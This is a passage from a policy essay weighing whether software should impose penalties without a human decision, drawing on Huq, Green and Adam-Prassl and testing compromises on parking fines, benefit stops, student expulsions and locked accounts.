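Shany (2023) tests the right itself against three past justifications for new human rights: moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. These criteria mostly describe how rights have won recognition, so meeting all three would not necessarily answer Huq's objection. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considers the motives for Article 22 of the GDPR, from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". This is close to Huq's verdict, but Huq wants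 better machines, while Adam-Prassl wants the law to foster human agency by additional or alternative means, since a human in the loop can no longer do so alone.

### Inconsistent and expensive humans

The case against exclusion also includes evidence that human discretion can make decisions less consistent and less accurate. Huq's most striking example is the American federal sentencing guidelines, which work much like a simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court made them advisory rather than binding. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Huq also cites research in which probation officers who overrode a risk assessment made it less accurate.

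This is good evidence that discretion can do harm, but it isn't quite evidence about flags. The judges were choosing a sentence after a conviction, and the probation officers were predicting who would reoffend. Neither group was checking whether a suspect had broken a rule. Consistency is also not enough by itself, since Robodebt was very consistent and still did harm.

Human review is slow, which is the more practical objection to excluding automated sanctions. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have software recommend rulings on unemployment benefits, which would cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. At that rate, an agency could clear a year's backlog in about ten days. Claimants would wait less, and fewer breaches would go unpunished for lack of time to review them. Delay can be worse when there is a victim, such as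 a user who is harassed every evening while the complaint sits in a queue.

A provisional measure can deal with the harassment tonight, and the penalty can wait until someone has looked at it. Whether review costs too much depends on how long it takes and what is at stake. If an officer costs €36 an hour, five minutes of her time costs €3 and three hours cost €108. Spending €3 to review a €40 parking fine is tolerable, but spending €108 is absurd. Yet €108 is very little to spend before ending a student's degree. Cost is therefore a good argument against careful review of trivial penalties, but not of serious ones.

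### When approval makes a bad system look better

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, objects to human oversight for a different reason. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight required. It also found that, by assuming otherwise, the policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms without correcting them. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can both blame the reviewer. *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (Green and Kak, 2021) adds that agencies now ask people to make up for the shortcomings of these tools, many of which were adopted because of human deficiencies.

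Nevada's plan shows how this could happen. A referee who agrees with the software signs its recommendation, but one who disagrees has to revise the document, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. Every ruling carries a referee's name, even though the referee has five minutes to review the case and a good reason to agree with the software. Claimants may accept rulings they would have fought if they had known how little the referee added.

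If human review doesn't work, that doesn't justify saving the reviewer's salary and letting the software decide. An agency with faulty software defends it by saying that a person checks the results. When the check doesn't work, the agency loses that defence, but the software is still faulty. Removing the reviewer would end the false reassurance, while the mistaken penalties would continue. Green rejects both leaving such algorithms to run by themselves and banning them all. He wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and he wants the public to be able to refuse. He also dislikes relying on review after the event, because it puts the work on people whom the system has already harmed.

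Huq and Green therefore agree that a reviewer often adds little, but they disagree about what to do next. Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which at a minimum means software that doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's usual standards. Green would keep the software out until the agency has justified using it. Under Huq's approach, nobody could insist on a human, so institutions or courts would have to repair bad systems. He acknowledges that many of the systems governments now use are highly flawed.

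Automation may also be hard to reverse. Karanicolas, who likewise finds a human in the loop unsatisfactory, wants agencies to plan for retiring systems that don't perform as intended. But Citron reports that a Florida department cut its workforce by 43% after automating benefits. An agency in that position can't simply switch the software off, because many of the people who knew how to do the work have left.

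### Four compromises and four cases

Several positions lie between banning automated sanctions and allowing them without restriction. An institution could let software clear people but never penalise them. It could automate only small, reversible penalties for breaches that need no judgement, or it could automate penalties more widely and offer an easy appeal. Under Green's approach, it would have to prove that its review works before using a flagging system at all. The table applies each position to four cases.

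| | Automate clearance only | Automate small, reversible penalties only | Automate, with an easy appeal | Prove the review works first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | Safe, but costs about €3 a fine | Fits well if the driver can object before paying | Cheap, but many innocent drivers will just pay | More than a small fine needs |
| Benefit stop | Fits well if the officer hears the claimant first | No automation | Help comes after the rent is due | Could expose a missing check early |
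| Expulsion | A person decides, perhaps on bad evidence | No automation | The student may lose a term | Tests the evidence and the panel |
| Locked account | Too slow for a theft unless the rule exempts holds | Short holds, no closures | Fails if the lock also blocks the appeal | Needed, since rushed reviewers may judge badly |

A council can refund a €40 fine issued by a car park camera, and in most cases the decision to fine requires no judgment. But the fine is only reversible if any late fees and penalty points are cancelled too. Even when appealing is easy, many drivers may pay fines they don't owe. If 500 of 10,000 fines are wrong, and one in five of those drivers appeals and wins, the other 400 wrongly pay a total of €16,000. It would be better to send the photograph first and let the fine take effect only if the driver doesn't object within a month. If she objects, an officer would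 decide. A driver who never opens the letter would still pay without a human decision, so the sanction would remain automated, but most people could probably accept that for a €40 fine.

Suppose a claimant misses an appointment and loses four weeks of benefit. The loss is serious for her, and back pay doesn't undo an eviction. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, call for meaningful opportunities to challenge decisions based on scores, and a challenge she can make only after payments stop is not very meaningful. Automating only the clearing of flags works much better here. The software could detect that she turned up that afternoon and close the flag, and an officer would ask the other flagged claimants what happened.

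Hardly anyone would let software alone expel a student, but it is harder to say whether involving a person is enough. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the US Supreme Court required some kind of notice and hearing for disciplined pupils at public schools but gave little detail, and Huq cites the case to show how little the law may demand. A university could comply by holding a five-minute meeting about an AI-writing score. Testing whether the review catches false flags would do more for the student. Before using the detector, the university could give its panels a hundred flagged essays that it knows to be honest work and count how many of those students they would expel.

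Locked accounts are the most awkward case. A short lock can't wait for a person, because a thief may be emptying the account, but permanent closure can. Requiring a person to decide each closure may not be enough protection. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarizes Green's remarks to the Financial Times about Gmail's spam protection. Green warns that overseers have many cases and little time, and says that people may not be good at deciding on account bans or evaluating such decisions.

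When spammers open accounts by the thousand, most of those accounts have no honest owner, and reviewing every one would take reviewers' time away from the real owners. A platform could suspend such accounts automatically and have a person decide any objection before the closure becomes final. Owners must be able to object without receiving an email at the locked account. The platform should also keep their photographs and messages until it has decided, because deleting them earlier would do some of the damage of a closure.

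These positions are compatible. If an institution automates only clearance, people still decide on sanctions, and requiring proof is a way to check whether they decide well. An institution would do well to adopt both for an expulsion or a benefit stop.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

If software wrongly penalised only one person in a million, anyone who opposes automated sanctions because of mistakes should drop the objection, at least for breaches that need no judgement. Anyone who still objects believes that the institution owes people something besides accuracy, such as a hearing or a person who takes responsibility. Conversely, if reviewers corrected ten wrongful penalties for each mistake they added, Huq's argument from accuracy would fail, though he could still say that human review can be good policy without being a right.

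Real institutions fall somewhere in between, and nobody knows exactly where. Evidence is needed on whether reviewers correct more penalty decisions than they make worse, whether innocent people appeal more often than guilty ones, and whether institutions fix their software once people can no longer insist on human review. The field trials described earlier tested investigations and services, not penalties. An agency could learn more about penalties without automating them. Its software would record the penalty it would have imposed while officers continued to make the decisions, and an independent team would then reinvestigate a random sample of the cases.

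No such study could settle how many guilty people we should let off to spare one innocent person, or whether someone may sign away a hearing in return for a discount. Other disputes look factual but depend on what ought to count, such as whether Dana's late form was a simple breach. The official who cancelled her fine thought that her stay in hospital should count.
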